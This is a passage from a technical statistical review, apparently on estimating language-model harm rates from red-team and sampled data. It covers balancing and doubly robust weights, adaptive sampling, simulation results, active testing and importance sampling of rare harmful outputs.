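The usual theory for estimated probabilities assumes that the sampler eventually stops changing its behaviour. Kato (2021), in *Adaptive Doubly Robust Estimator from Non-stationary Logging Policy*, requires only that its average behaviour settles. The setting resembles a company's monitoring system. Production prompts arrive one at a time, the system decides which outputs to send to a judge, and the judge's labels influence later decisions. Let $\pi_s(x)$ be the probability that the system sends the output of a prompt with covariates $x$ to the judge at time $s$. The condition is

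$$\frac1t\sum_{s=1}^t \pi_s(x)\longrightarrow \alpha(x),$$

where $\alpha(x)$ is a fixed function that doesn't depend on chance events in a particular run.

A system that judges all medical prompts on odd days and none on even days meets this condition, because its average probability settles at one half. Recorded-probability weighting fails on even days, when the probability is zero. The two-stage campaign does not meet the condition, because the average probability of the weapons prompts has no single limit. It approaches 0.7 in runs where those prompts do better at first and 0.3 in the others.

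At each time $t$, Kato's augmented estimator uses only data from before $t$ to estimate the probability and fit the harm model. A later prompt therefore can't change the weight of an earlier outcome, which prevents the correlation that biased the three-prompt campaign. The theory also requires the estimates to improve quickly enough. If the sampler's probabilities settle, the product of the two models' errors must shrink faster than $1/\sqrt t$, much as with fixed selection. Under the weaker condition on averages, Kato offers two versions. The one with simpler conditions performed worse in simulations than the other, whose conditions are difficult to verify.

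Fitting on past data is a particular problem for balancing weights, because the weight of prompt $t$ comes from a fit that balanced only the first $t-1$ prompts, so the final sample may not balance. Suppose role-play appears in 5% of production prompts, but in 50% of the red team's prompts in the first part of a campaign and 90% in the second. Weights fitted to the first part are 0.1 for role-play and 1.9 for other prompts. If the evaluator applies them to the second part, role-play gets 32% of the weight instead of 5%. Refitting on the second part would restore the 5%, but each prompt's weight would again depend on later prompts.

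The augmented estimator reduces the damage, since the imbalance then affects only the errors of the harm model. A more reliable solution is for the red team to search freely during a pilot, then write down a fixed procedure for generating prompts and follow it throughout a second stage. Given the pilot, selection in the second stage no longer depends on the new answers. The evaluator can fit exact balancing weights to the second-stage prompts alone, and all the results for fixed selection apply. The evaluator loses the pilot data, and Niu and Ren note that such splitting usually makes an estimate less precise.

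### Errors that remain with more data

In the examples so far, every prompt of a given kind had the same harm probability, so the bias disappeared in large samples or after pooling. The bias remains if prompts with identical covariates have different harm probabilities, because an adaptive sampler will find the ones more likely to produce harm.

Suppose all prompts in a sample have the same covariates. In production, 10% of prompts with these covariates have wordings that elicit a harmful answer with probability 82%, and the other 90% have wordings that do so with probability 2%, so the true harm rate is 10%. A program sends the same wording again after a harmful answer and draws a new wording at random from production after a harmless one.

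The program sends a vulnerable wording $1/(1-0.82)\approx5.56$ times on average before it draws a harmless answer, and any other wording $1/(1-0.02)\approx1.02$ times. The average wording therefore gets $0.1\times5.56+0.9\times1.02\approx1.47$ attempts, exactly one of which ends in a harmless answer. In the long run the share of harmful answers is

$$1-\frac{1}{1.47}\approx32\%.$$

Balancing weights leave this share at 32%, because every prompt has the same covariates. More attempts only narrow the interval around the wrong number. If every wording had a harm probability of 10%, the same rule would give a long-run share of 10%. The bias arises because the search is adaptive and the wordings differ in ways the covariates miss, so selection is not ignorable.

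Recorded-probability weighting doesn't apply to this program either, because after a harmful answer every other wording has a probability of zero. But an evaluator who knows which attempts were fresh draws, about 680 of every 1,000, can use those alone. Each is a random production prompt, so the harm rate among them tends to 10%. Human red-teamers have no comparable fresh draws, since even their first attempt on a new topic is influenced by what they learned from the previous one.

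Some archives keep only the attempts that succeeded. Every outcome in such a sample is harmful, so any weighted average gives a harm rate of 100%. If the archive instead keeps every harmful output and a random 5% of the harmless ones, the evaluator can recover the rate by giving each harmless output a weight of 20 and each harmful one a weight of 1. For example, 1,000 attempts at a harm rate of 10% leave about 45 harmless outputs and 100 harmful ones in the archive. The raw share of harmful outputs is 69%, and weighting brings it back to about 10%. A red team that submits only its successes should also report how many attempts it made for each kind of prompt, because the evaluator needs at least those counts to estimate the rate.

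A developer may also patch the model between rounds of red-teaming. Weights that balance prompt covariates can then combine outputs from different versions into a rate that matches no version. Suppose weapons and medical prompts each make up half of production traffic. Before the patch, their harm probabilities are 20% and 10%, or 15% overall. Afterwards, they are 2% and 1%, or 1.5% overall. The red team sends 450 weapons and 50 medical prompts in the first round, and the reverse in the second. Balancing the subjects over both rounds gives an expected rate of about 10%, mainly because most of the weapons results come from the old model.

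Recorded probabilities don't solve this problem. The expected value of each weighted outcome is the harm rate of the version in use at the time, so the average estimates the mean rate of the two versions, 8.25%. Li and Zhao (2026), in *Design-based theory for causal inference from adaptive experiments*, warn that methods that assume identically distributed units can be biased when the units change over time. They prove that inverse-probability weighting is still unbiased for the average over such units, but their proof assumes that the outcome each choice would produce at each time is fixed. This assumption holds for patches made on a schedule but not for patches made in response to the red team's findings, because the answer to a later prompt then depends on which prompts came before it.

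To estimate the current version's harm rate, the evaluator should use only outputs from that version. Even then, rerunning old prompts can underestimate the rate if the developer has used them to patch the model. Suppose a red team tried 500 role-play prompts about weapons and 100 of them drew harmful answers. If the developer patches the model to refuse only those 100 wordings, rerunning the 500 prompts may produce no harmful answers, but new prompts of the same kind will still draw them about 20% of the time. The old and new prompts can have identical covariates, so weighting on covariates would not reveal the difference. The evaluator needs prompts that the developer didn't use to make the patch.

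### Estimated sampling policies

Fitting balancing weights amounts to estimating how often the sampler chose each kind of prompt relative to production. Leiner and colleagues get valid normal intervals in large samples even with flexible machine-learning models, a misspecified outcome model and a sampler that never settles, but all of these results assume that the evaluator knows the sampler's probabilities. In September 2026 they listed as an open question under what conditions an evaluator could estimate the probabilities and still have a normally distributed estimate. Kato's condition on the average probability gives a partial answer for weights fitted only to past data, but not for balancing weights fitted to a whole red-team campaign after it ends.

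## Simulation studies of the weights

In a simulation, the researcher writes the rule that selects the units and the formula for their outcomes, and so can calculate the exact error of any estimate. Most simulations of balancing weights estimate the effect of a treatment, but this problem has the same form as estimating a harm rate, because the treated units correspond to the selected sample and the whole population corresponds to production traffic.

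### Kang and Schafer's design

In *Demystifying Double Robustness* (2007), Kang and Schafer built a population in which reasonable-looking propensity models fail badly. Each unit has four independent standard normal variables, $Z_1$ to $Z_4$. The outcome is $210+27.4Z_1+13.7(Z_2+Z_3+Z_4)$ plus standard normal noise, and the log odds of selection are $-Z_1+0.5Z_2-0.25Z_3-0.1Z_4$. About half the units enter the sample. The average outcome is 210 in the population and about 200 among the selected units. The analyst has 200 or 1,000 units and sees four transformations of the $Z$ variables, such as $\exp(Z_1/2)$, instead of the variables themselves.

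When the analyst fits the propensity and outcome models to the transformed variables, both models are somewhat wrong. Inverse-propensity weighting then has very large errors, and none of the doubly robust methods that Kang and Schafer tried improved on ordinary regression.

A version with one variable shows how this happens. Suppose the true log odds are $-Z$ and the analyst approximates them by a straight line in $\exp(Z/2)$. The line that fits best on average is close to the truth for most units, but it gives a selected unit with $Z=3$ a weight of about 180 instead of 21, and one with $Z=4$ about 17,000 instead of 56. Larger samples are more likely to contain such a unit, so collecting more data can make the estimate worse.

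Balancing weights can't fail in this way. In a population of 1,000, a weight of 17,000 would give one unit about 94% of the total weight and make the weighted average of $\exp(Z/2)$ about 7. The balance equation rules this out because it requires the weighted average to match the population average, which is 1.13. The estimate can still be biased, because the outcome isn't linear in the transformed variables.

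### The choice of divergence

Hines and Miles used 20 independent normal covariates, three of which affected selection, and a continuous outcome with a true average of 1. They trained each method on 2,000 units, applied it to 10,000 others and repeated this 100 times. The table gives the median absolute difference between the weighted estimate and the estimate based on the true density ratios.

| Method | Neural network | Boosted trees |
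|---|---|---|
| Fitted propensity, inverted | 0.822 | 0.630 |
| Squared error | 0.078 | 0.244 |
| Kullback–Leibler | 0.045 | 0.188 |
| Negative binomial | 0.039 | 0.121 |
| Itakura–Saito | 0.034 | 0.076 |

Fitting the ratio directly did much better than inverting a propensity, but an evaluator with red-team data shouldn't expect the same gain. The negative binomial and propensity methods both use the logistic regression loss and differ only in what they predict. The propensity method separates treated from untreated units and inverts the result, while the negative binomial method separates treated units from the whole population and uses the odds. An evaluator who pools red-team and production prompts and takes the odds is already using the negative binomial method. The Kullback–Leibler method did slightly worse than the negative binomial method in this simulation.

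Hines and Miles suggest that squared error performed worst of the divergences because it overfits the largest ratios. In another experiment, where 95% of the true ratios lay between 0.82 and 1.21, the choice of divergence had no clear effect. They recommend the negative binomial or Itakura–Saito divergence when large ratios are a concern. They didn't test confidence intervals.

Kato reported interval coverage in the 2026 paper on Bregman divergences. The synthetic data had 3,000 units, three normal covariates and a true treatment effect of 5. The log odds of treatment included squares and products of the covariates. In each of 100 repetitions, Kato fitted the weights and the outcome model with small neural networks on one half of the data and estimated the effect on the other half.

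| Weights | Plain: mean squared error | Plain: coverage of 95% interval | Augmented: mean squared error | Augmented: coverage of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True propensity | 1.44 | 84% | 0.01 | 98% |
| Squared error, better of two links | 0.49 | 98% | 0.08 | 89% |
| Kullback–Leibler | about 1.50 | 68–73% | 0.10 | 77–81% |
| Fitted propensity | 3.79 | 32% | 0.23 | 60% |

The augmented estimate in the top row also uses the true outcome model. Both divergences performed better than the fitted propensity, with or without augmentation. Augmentation reduced the error of every method but didn't make the Kullback–Leibler intervals reliable. The outcome model alone had a mean squared error of about 0.4, and its intervals covered the true effect at most 12% of the time.

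The ranking changed on a second dataset, which combines simulated outcomes with real covariates from the Infant Health and Development Program, a study of premature babies. The dataset has 747 units and 25 covariates, and Kato ran 1,000 repetitions. With neural networks, the augmented estimates were nearly tied, with mean squared errors between 0.31 and 0.43. Coverage was 94% for Kullback–Leibler, 90% for the fitted propensity and 100% for squared error, whose intervals were too wide.

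With a kernel method that builds its predictions from 100 bell-shaped functions, the augmented estimate under squared error had a mean squared error of about 20, and its intervals never covered the true effect. For plain weighting, the fitted propensity had a lower mean squared error than Kullback–Leibler (1.22 against 1.78), but its intervals covered the true effect only 81% of the time, against 93% for Kullback–Leibler. A fitted propensity can therefore be more accurate than balancing, and squared error can be the best choice on one dataset and the worst on another. Kullback–Leibler was never the most accurate for plain weighting in these results, but it avoided the worst failures.

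### When both models are wrong

Kwon and colleagues designed a simulation that varies the outcome model separately from the noise. Each of 1,000 repetitions has 1,000 units with three independent normal covariates, all with mean 2 and variance 1. One outcome formula is $1+x_1-x_2$ plus noise. The other adds $0.5x_1x_2+0.3(x_2^2-1)$, which makes it nonlinear in the covariates. They sample units from strata defined by whether $x_2$ and $x_3$ are above or below 2. If the strata have different sampling rates, the selection probability jumps at 2, and a logistic model that is linear in the covariates can't reproduce the jump.

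With the linear outcome, balancing the three covariate averages removes the bias under any divergence. The other outcome formula is a harder test. If units with $x_2$ above 2 are four times as likely to be selected as those below, the unweighted sample average is about 0.57 above the true average of 4.2. By a calculation not in the paper, squared-error weights that balance the three averages give an estimate about 0.09 too low in large samples. Kullback–Leibler weights have no bias, even though they assume the wrong selection model and omit two terms of the outcome formula.

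This success depends on where the selection probability jumps. When it jumps at the mean of a normal covariate, Kullback–Leibler weights that match the mean also match the variance. If the jump were at 3 instead, with the same fourfold difference, the unweighted average would be 0.74 too high and the Kullback–Leibler estimate would be 0.11 too high. A simulation with the jump at the mean therefore makes these weights look more robust than they are.

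Beręsewicz, Szymkowiak and Chlebicki (2025), in *Quantile balancing inverse probability weighting for non-probability samples*, match parts of each covariate's distribution as well as its total, by balancing indicators such as whether the covariate is below its population median. In the example with the jump at 2, balancing the median of $x_2$ would make the weights correct. In their simulations, the method had lower bias and mean squared error and was robust to a wrong model. They also applied it to a binary outcome, whether a job vacancy in Poland was aimed at Ukrainian workers.

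Quantile balancing would help with a covariate such as prompt length, because a weighted red-team sample can have the right average length but far too few very long prompts. A yes-or-no feature such as role-play framing has no distribution beyond its share, so the method adds nothing there. Matching the quantiles of each covariate separately also doesn't balance combinations of covariates, and imbalance in those combinations caused most of the error in the four-cell example.

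In the second part of Kwon and colleagues' design, the noise variance grows with the covariates. This matters because squared-error weights have the smallest variance among weights that balance the covariates only if every outcome has the same noise variance (Kwon, Kim and Qiu, 2024, *Generalized entropy calibration for analyzing voluntary survey data*). In the simulation, the noise variance ranges from 0.5 to 4, a factor of eight, for units within two standard deviations of the covariate means. In the four-cell example, it varies by a factor of 1,600.

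### Estimated probabilities that outperform the true ones

The simulations above all fix the selection rule in advance. Kato, Yasui and McAlinn (2021), in *The Adaptive Doubly Robust Estimator for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments*, simulated a sampler whose choices depend on earlier outcomes. At each step, an algorithm sees ten normal covariates and chooses one of three options, to learn which is most likely to succeed. Each outcome is 1 or 0, and the three success probabilities sum to 1. The researchers then estimated the success rate under a different, fixed rule for choosing options. The table gives the root-mean-square error over 100 repetitions, and the coverage of nominal 95% intervals, for one of the two algorithms they tested.

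| Estimator | Error, 100 steps | Coverage, 100 steps | Error, 1,000 steps | Coverage, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Augmented, estimated probabilities | 0.106 | 86% | 0.030 | 93% |
| Augmented, true probabilities | 0.139 | 87% | 0.061 | 87% |
| Plain weighting, true probabilities | 0.158 | 80% | 0.083 | 88% |
| Plain weighting, estimated probabilities | 0.144 | 73% | 0.133 | 7% |
| Outcome model alone | 0.116 | 29% | 0.033 | 22% |
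| Augmented, stabilised | 0.161 | 34% | 0.189 | 0% |

With 1,000 steps, the augmented estimator had half the error when it used estimated probabilities instead of the true ones. Kato and colleagues call this a paradox because discarding correct information improved the estimate.

Statisticians already knew of a similar effect in plain weighting with fixed selection. Suppose half of production prompts are about weapons, and a sampler that chooses weapons prompts with probability 0.5 happens to draw 520 of them in a sample of 1,000. Weighting by the true probability gives these prompts 52% of the total weight, while weighting by the observed frequency, 0.52, gives them the correct 50%. Estimating the probability this way lowers the variance because it removes chance imbalances. This probably helps explain why squared-error weights beat the true propensity for plain weighting in the synthetic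 data with three covariates.

That argument doesn't explain the adaptive result, because in an augmented estimator the outcome model has already accounted for most of the chance imbalance. Kato and colleagues prove that their augmented estimator has the same large-sample variance with estimated probabilities as with true ones, and that this variance is the semiparametric efficiency bound if the sampler's behaviour stabilises. Estimated probabilities therefore don't improve efficiency in large samples, so the difference must arise in samples too small for the large-sample theory to apply.

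Their explanation is that the sampler's true probabilities are sometimes close to zero early on, which produces huge weights. A fitted model smooths these probabilities over time. For example, suppose a sampler chooses a kind of prompt with probability 0.01 on odd attempts and 0.59 on even ones, regardless of the outcomes. The true probabilities give weights proportional to 100 and 1.7, while the average probability of 0.3 gives a constant weight proportional to 3.3. Both are unbiased over a pair of attempts if the harm probability is constant. But the noise variance is proportional to the average of $1/e_t$, which is about 51 with the true probabilities and 3.3 with the average probability. In experiments for the 2021 paper on average probabilities, Kato also found that weighting by the average was more stable than weighting by the probability at each step.

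Further experiments support this explanation. Kato and colleagues turned four classification datasets into similar problems, and estimated probabilities usually gave smaller errors than true ones. When they replaced the adaptive sampler with a fixed one, the true probabilities did better. True probabilities also sometimes did better with adaptive sampling. In one setting with images of handwritten digits, the error was 0.061 with true probabilities and 0.117 with estimated ones. Each comparison used only ten repetitions, so small differences are weak evidence.

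The result gives only limited support for balancing weights fitted after a red-team campaign. Plain weighting with estimated probabilities barely improved between 100 and 1,000 steps, while its coverage fell from 73% to 7%. This suggests a bias that more data doesn't remove. The successful version used an outcome model and fitted everything on past data only. None of these simulations tested balancing weights fitted to a whole campaign.

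The stabilised estimator performed poorly, but Kato and colleagues had adapted Hadad and colleagues' weights to depend on the current unit's covariates, which the original theorem doesn't allow. Weights that vary with these covariates change the population that the average represents, which probably explains why the error didn't shrink. The simulation therefore gives reason to avoid that adaptation, but not to avoid stabilisation that follows the theorem.

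### What transfers to harm rates

The clearest lesson for harm rates is that an evaluator shouldn't invert small fitted propensities without checking the resulting weights. The problem comes from how large those weights can be, so it should be at least as serious in red-team data. The rankings of divergences are much less likely to apply to harm rates, because they changed between two datasets within the same paper and most of these simulations use continuous or common outcomes.

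The simulated weights are also less extreme than those an evaluator should expect. In the Hines and Miles policy experiment, a treated unit's true weight is at least 1, and about 96% of treated units have a weight below 2.84. By contrast, the weights in the four-cell example range from 0.008 to 9.34, a factor of more than 1,000.

Small errors in the weights can be serious when harm is rare. Hines and Miles point out that the error of a weighted average is at most the root-mean-square error of the density ratio times the root-mean-square outcome. Their best neural network had a ratio error of 0.578. For a red-team sample in which 10.2% of outputs are harmful, the same ratio error would guarantee only that the estimate is within about 18,500 per 100,000 of the one the true ratios would give. By comparison, the true harm rate in the four-cell example is 115 per 100,000. The actual error could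 be far smaller, but the accuracy of the density ratio isn't enough to establish that.

A hundred repetitions are also too few for rare harms. In the four-cell example, only about one sample in 100 contains a harmful output from an ordinary prompt, so a simulation with 100 repetitions has a 37% chance of never producing such a sample. The estimated root-mean-square error would then be about 22 per 100,000 instead of the true 95, even with correct weights. Hines and Miles report the median error over repetitions, which would hide the large error from the rare sample even if it appeared.

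None of the simulations described here combines balancing weights, an adaptive sampler and rare binary outcomes. One that did could start with a population of prompts with 20 yes-or-no features and a length. Harm probabilities would range from about 1 in 10,000 for ordinary prompts to 0.2 for certain combinations, with an overall harm rate between 10 and 100 per 100,000. The researchers would vary three things:

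- **The sampler.** One version would follow a fixed rule, another would adapt while recording its probabilities and keeping a floor under them, and another would repeat wordings that had worked, using differences the covariates don't capture.
- **The estimator.** Kullback–Leibler weights would balance single features in one version and pairs in another, each with and without an outcome model. The alternatives would be logistic odds, recorded probabilities and a uniform production sample of the same size.
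- **The sample size.** Campaigns of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 prompts would show whether the errors shrink with more data.

For each combination, the researchers should report the bias, the root-mean-square error and how often the interval lies entirely below or entirely above the true rate. With 10,000 repetitions, the standard error of a 95% coverage figure would be about 0.2 percentage points. In a setting like the four-cell example, about 100 of the simulated samples would contain a harmful output from an ordinary prompt. The researchers can draw outcomes from the assumed harm probabilities, so they don't need to run a language model or pay anyone to judge outputs.

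## Experiments on language models

No published study appears to have fitted balancing weights to red-team prompts and compared the result with a harm rate measured in deployment. The nearest experiments on language models reweight prompts, raters or sampled outputs. Prompt weights can correct for how a red team or logging system chose the prompts. Rater weights correct for who judged the outputs, and output weights reduce the number of samples needed to measure how often a given prompt leads to a harmful output. Rater and output weights can improve the outcomes that go into a prompt-weighted estimate, but they do not change which prompts are in the sample.

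### Reweighting conversations and raters together

In *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025) study the problem closest to estimating harm rates. They consider a developer who has crowdworkers' ratings of a chatbot's answers and wants to estimate the average rating that a different group of people would give to a different set of conversations. Some crowdworkers also drop out before rating, perhaps because the content is upsetting. The developer can get cheap extra ratings, which they call persona ratings, by asking another language model to rate answers as a person of a given age, gender, race and education.

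Let $W$ stand for a rater's traits and the conversation together, let $\hat Y$ be the persona rating, and let $C$ be 1 if the human finished the rating and 0 otherwise. Their estimate is a version of the augmented estimator:

$$\hat\theta=\frac1N\sum_{j\in T}\hat\mu(W_j,\hat Y_j)+\frac1n\sum_i C_i\,\hat\beta(W_i)\,\big[Y_i-\hat\mu(W_i,\hat Y_i)\big].$$

The model $\hat\mu$ predicts the human rating, using the persona rating as one of its predictors. An accurate persona rating therefore improves the predictions, and a poor one doesn't by itself bias the estimate. The weight $\hat\beta$ estimates the density ratio divided by the probability that the rater finishes. If a combination of rater and conversation is twice as common in the target as in the sample, and half of such raters finish, its weight is 4.

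Estimating the two parts separately and dividing one by the other would compound their errors. Guerdan and colleagues instead fit the whole weight at once, by choosing the function $\beta$ that minimises

$$E_S\big[C\,\beta(W)^2\big]-2E_T\big[\beta(W)\big].$$

This is twice the squared-error loss for learning a density ratio, restricted to finished ratings. They use a small neural network for $\beta$, so the weighted averages match the target only approximately. They also split the ratings into five parts and, for each part, use models fit on the other four.

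Guerdan and colleagues tested the method on one synthetic dataset and two public collections of chatbot conversations. In PRISM, the sample contains conversations that users were asked to steer towards controversial topics, and the target contains unguided ones. GPT-5 stood in for human raters and rated helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 100. In DICES, people rated the harmfulness of 300 conversations on a four-point scale, and each conversation received 25 ratings. The sample conversations involve one type of harm, while the target conversations involve several. For both collections, they varied the difference between sample and target, the dropout rate and the quality of the persona ratings, with 40 trials per setting. The table gives the average absolute error and the coverage of nominal 95% intervals.

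| Method | PRISM: error | PRISM: coverage | DICES: error | DICES: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted human ratings | 1.30 | 0% | 0.10 | 0% |
| Persona ratings alone | 10.00 | 0% | 0.34 | 0% |
| Predicted ratings alone | 0.83 | 2% | 0.05 | 4% |
| Weights alone | 25.49 | 0% | 0.17 | 7% |
| RePPI | 0.63 | 66% | 0.04 | 40% |
| Augmented, weight fitted in two parts | 0.68 | 82% | 0.05 | 32% |
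| Augmented, weight fitted at once | 0.46 | 93% | 0.02 | 86% |

RePPI is a recent method that combines human and model ratings but assumes that the sample and target come from the same population. The new method has better coverage than RePPI on DICES partly because its intervals are wider (0.09 points, against 0.05 for RePPI). On PRISM, fitting the weight in one step gave better coverage and slightly narrower intervals than fitting it in two parts.

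Weighting alone did worse than no correction. Guerdan and colleagues divided the weighted sum of ratings by the number of ratings instead of the sum of the weights, so weights that are too small on average shrink the estimate. If the true average on PRISM were 75, weights averaging 0.66 would produce an error of about 25 points, which may be what happened. Weights that balance a constant always have the right average, so they avoid this problem. The augmented estimator is less affected because it applies the weights to residuals instead of whole ratings.

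These results support combining weights with an outcome model, but the outcomes don't resemble rare harms, because every rating on a scale carries some information about the average, whereas almost every harm label is zero. The selection is also mild. The unweighted average was off by 1.3 points out of 100 on PRISM and 0.1 points on DICES, while the red-team sample in the four-cell example overstates the harm rate by a factor of 89. Even with mild selection, the best method's DICES intervals missed the true average in 14% of trials. A closer test would be to estimate the share of DICES ratings in the most harmful category, since the theory also covers yes-or-no ratings.

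The persona ratings in most of these trials were human ratings with artificial errors added. Coverage was adequate on both collections when the persona ratings had a correlation of at least 0.65 with human ratings. Ratings from real models had lower correlations on DICES, 0.43 for GPT-5 and 0.23 for GPT-4o Mini, though several models gave about the same coverage as artificial ratings with a correlation of 0.6.

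### Active testing

In active testing, a program draws prompts from a fixed pool with recorded probabilities, so nobody has to estimate the selection. The weights differ slightly from ordinary inverse probabilities because the program never draws the same prompt twice. Suppose it has judged $t-1$ prompts from a pool of $N$ and draws the next from the remainder with probability $q_t$. The harms found so far are known exactly, and $Y_t/q_t$ is an unbiased estimate of the total among the remaining prompts. So

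$$a_t=\frac1N\Big[\sum_{s<t}Y_s+\frac{Y_t}{q_t}\Big]$$

has an expected value equal to the pool's harm rate. A plain average of these terms would give early draws more influence than later ones. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, combine them so that every draw has an expected weight of 1. After $n$ draws, the estimate is

$$\hat\theta=\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^n v_tY_t,\qquad v_t=1+\frac{N-n}{N-t}\left(\frac{1}{(N-t+1)\,q_t}-1\right).$$

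With a pool of 10,000 prompts and a budget of 100 judgments, the first prompt the program draws gets a weight of 0.11 if its probability of being drawn was ten times the uniform probability, and 9.9 if it was a tenth. If the program draws uniformly or judges the whole pool, every weight is 1. Farquhar and colleagues also show that if the program can never draw some prompts, the estimate omits their share of the harm.

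Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Active Testing*, use this formula to evaluate models and ask which sampling probabilities make the estimate most precise. They recommend drawing each item with probability proportional to its expected loss, as predicted by a second model, the surrogate. For a harm rate, the loss is the harm label, so the program would draw prompts in proportion to their predicted probability of harm. This is ideal if the surrogate predicts each label with certainty, because the estimate then has no variance.

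It gains nothing when harm is a matter of chance. By a calculation not in the paper, if the pool is much larger than the sample and prompt $j$ has harm probability $m_j$, the variance of each weighted outcome is

$$\frac1{N^2}\sum_j\frac{m_j}{q_j}-\theta^2.$$

Drawing in proportion to $m_j$ makes this equal to $\theta-\theta^2$, the same variance as under uniform sampling. Drawing in proportion to $\sqrt{m_j}$ minimizes the variance. In the four-cell example with 1,000 judgments, the standard error is 107 per 100,000 under both uniform sampling and the proportional rule, and 47 under the square-root rule. The proportional rule takes only 8% of its draws from ordinary prompts, so a single harmful answer to one of them adds 1,145 per 100,000 to the estimate.

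Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, reduced the computation the method needs by using a fixed surrogate, which learns from a few examples in its prompt and can be smaller than the model under test. Across four text-classification tasks and budgets of up to 400 labels, the error of active testing was typically 32% lower than that of uniform sampling. One task was to recognise hate speech in posts from a white-supremacist forum, 11% of which were hateful. The experiment measured how well the model classified other people's posts, so it is evidence about sampling efficiency, not about harmful output.

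Active testing failed in one setting because of incorrect labels. Berrada and colleagues inspected the 45 film-review sentences with the highest loss and found that 75% were mislabelled. A capable surrogate predicts low loss on such sentences, so active testing rarely samples them and gives them large weights when it does. Removing the high-loss sentences solved the problem. The same problem could arise if a judge labels a harmless answer to an ordinary prompt as harmful, but deleting surprising harms would bias the estimated rate downwards.

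Estimation was even harder with free-form answers. In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried the Farquhar formula on four benchmarks where models write out their reasoning. It did no better than uniform sampling, whether they measured the surrogate's uncertainty by the wording or the meaning of its answers. They attribute this to the weights, which become very large when the surrogate is confident about a question that is difficult for the target model.

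Liu and colleagues' alternative sorts the questions into five groups by the surrogate's uncertainty and samples uniformly within each group. It then averages the results in each group and weights each average by the group's share of the pool. The estimate is unbiased even if the surrogate is poor, provided every group gets at least one draw. The method needed 15% to 28% fewer labels than uniform sampling for the same precision. They tested it only on questions whose final answers a program could extract and check, which excludes most judgments of harm.

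The rule for dividing the budget also spreads samples too evenly when harms are rare. It adds a constant of 0.75 to an estimated standard deviation that can't exceed 0.5, so the program never samples one group more than 1.67 times as densely as another. With the true harm probabilities for the four kinds of prompt, the rule gives a standard error of 87 per 100,000. The best allocation gives 46 per 100,000 and samples the most dangerous kind 40 times as densely as ordinary prompts.

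### The harm probability of a single prompt

A language model may refuse a prompt a thousand times and answer it harmfully once. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five open models without any jailbreak. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next word, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When the researchers instead sampled 10,000 random answers per request from the same model, 74% of the requests drew at least one harmful answer. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1.0% to 27.1%.

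Sampling 10,000 answers to every prompt is expensive. Angell and colleagues instead sample from a modified version of the model that is more likely to produce harmful answers, and weight each answer to undo the change. Let $p(y\mid x)$ be the probability that the original model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, let $q(y\mid x)$ be the same probability for the modified model, and let $h(y)$ be 1 if the judge labels the answer harmful. From $k$ sampled answers, the estimated harm probability of prompt $x$ is

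$$\hat p(x)=\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^k\frac{p(y_j\mid x)}{q(y_j\mid x)}\,h(y_j).$$

A harmful answer with a probability of 1 in 10,000 under the original model and 1 in 10 under the modified one gets a weight of 0.001. These weights are density ratios, like the weights on prompts, but they can be calculated directly because both models assign a known probability to every answer. The estimate is unbiased if the modified model can produce every answer the original can. Computing the probabilities requires access to the model's internals, so an outside evaluator couldn't use the method on most commercial models.

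The estimates matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. With 500 samples, the method could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000, whereas 500 ordinary samples would usually contain no harmful answers. But at that probability, even 10,000 ordinary samples contain only one harmful answer on average, so the comparison can't confirm much smaller estimates.

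The experiment also showed that harm depends strongly on wording. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 paraphrases of each request, without trying to make them more effective. For a request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, Phi-4's estimated harm probability was about 5 in a trillion with the original wording and 0.15% with the most harmful paraphrase. Picking the highest of 25 estimates exaggerates the typical effect, but many other requests also had paraphrases that changed the probability by several orders of magnitude. So if a red-teamer keeps only the most effective wording, weighting on topic, language and length will still leave the estimate too high.

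Wu and Hilton studied the complementary problem, in which prompts are random and the model's answer to each is fixed. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that Wu and Hilton estimated the probability of one specific word fragment under a synthetic distribution of prompts. This probability has the same form as a harm rate, but estimating a production harm rate also requires real prompts, random answers and a judge who recognises harm in any wording.

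### Per-prompt probabilities in a weighted estimate

The harm rate is the average of the per-prompt harm probability over production traffic. An evaluator with balancing weights $w_i$ can therefore replace each yes-or-no outcome with an estimated probability:

$$\hat\theta=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,\hat p(x_i)}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

The estimate $\hat p(x_i)$ already includes the weights on answers, and $w_i$ corrects for the selection of prompts. No published experiment seems to have combined the two sets of weights, but the earlier examples show what an evaluator could gain by doing so.

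With 1,000 red-team prompts and weights that balance all four kinds, the standard error of the harm rate estimated from yes-or-no outcomes was 95 per 100,000. If prompts of the same kind have the same harm probability, and the evaluator estimates each prompt's probability with a standard error of half its value, the standard error of the harm rate falls to about 2 per 100,000. It falls because each ordinary prompt now contributes an estimate near 0.0001 instead of either zero or a very large amount.

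The gain is much smaller if harm is concentrated in a few prompts. Suppose one ordinary prompt in 1,000 has a 10% probability of harm and the rest have none. The average is still 0.0001, or 10 per 100,000, but about 90% of samples of 100 ordinary prompts will include no prompt that can produce harm, and drawing more answers per prompt does not change this. The standard error is then about 30 per 100,000. The paraphrase results suggest that real prompts are closer to this case.

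Per-prompt estimation also requires many judgments. At 500 answers per prompt, 1,000 prompts require 500,000 judgments. Using the same number to judge one answer to each of 500,000 random production prompts would give a standard error of about 5 per 100,000 without any balancing assumptions. Per-prompt estimation makes most sense when an evaluator has few production prompts but can generate and judge answers with little effort.

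### Forecasting from small to large query volumes

Jones and colleagues use each prompt's probability $p$ of producing the unwanted output to predict how the worst prompts become more dangerous as usage grows. The top 1% of prompts show roughly what to expect from the worst of 100, and the top 0.1% what to expect from the worst of 1,000. They transform $p$ to $-\log(-\log p)$ and plot the largest values against the logarithm of the number of prompts. Extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in random samples, suggests that the points should approach a straight line. They fit the line to the ten most dangerous prompts and extend it to larger numbers of prompts.

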